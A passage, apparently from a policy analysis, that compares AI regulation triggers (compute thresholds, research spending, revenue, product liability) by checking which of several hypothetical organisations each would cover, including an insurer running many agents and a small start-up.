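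Anthropic's combination and research spending alone both select only the large developer. They would differ for a carmaker that spent $1 billion a year on driving software but never trained a large model. Research spending alone would select the carmaker, while the combination would exclude it through the compute test. The combination's money test also excludes the university. Total revenue alone is a poor trigger because it selects the insurer and the university for being large organisations.

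Most of these rules don't cover the start-up or the insurer. Under a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the developer of the insurer's model has to test it and can cut the insurer off, but nobody has to check whether 10,000 agents should be able to approve payments. The start-up's model is below the threshold, so no company in its supply chain has to test anything. Its agents are probably weaker than the insurer's on long tasks, since a base model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP limits what a scaffold can achieve. On tasks where a program can check the answers, such as some kinds of hacking, repeated attempts could make up much of the difference.

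Sacks proposes product liability instead of an approval regime, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability needs no compute threshold and could apply to the start-up as readily as to the large developer. The EU's strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026. But a court can act only after the harm, and a company with $40 million in revenue can't pay for $1 billion in damage. Liability therefore gives the start-up less incentive to be careful than it gives the large developer, which the other triggers already cover.
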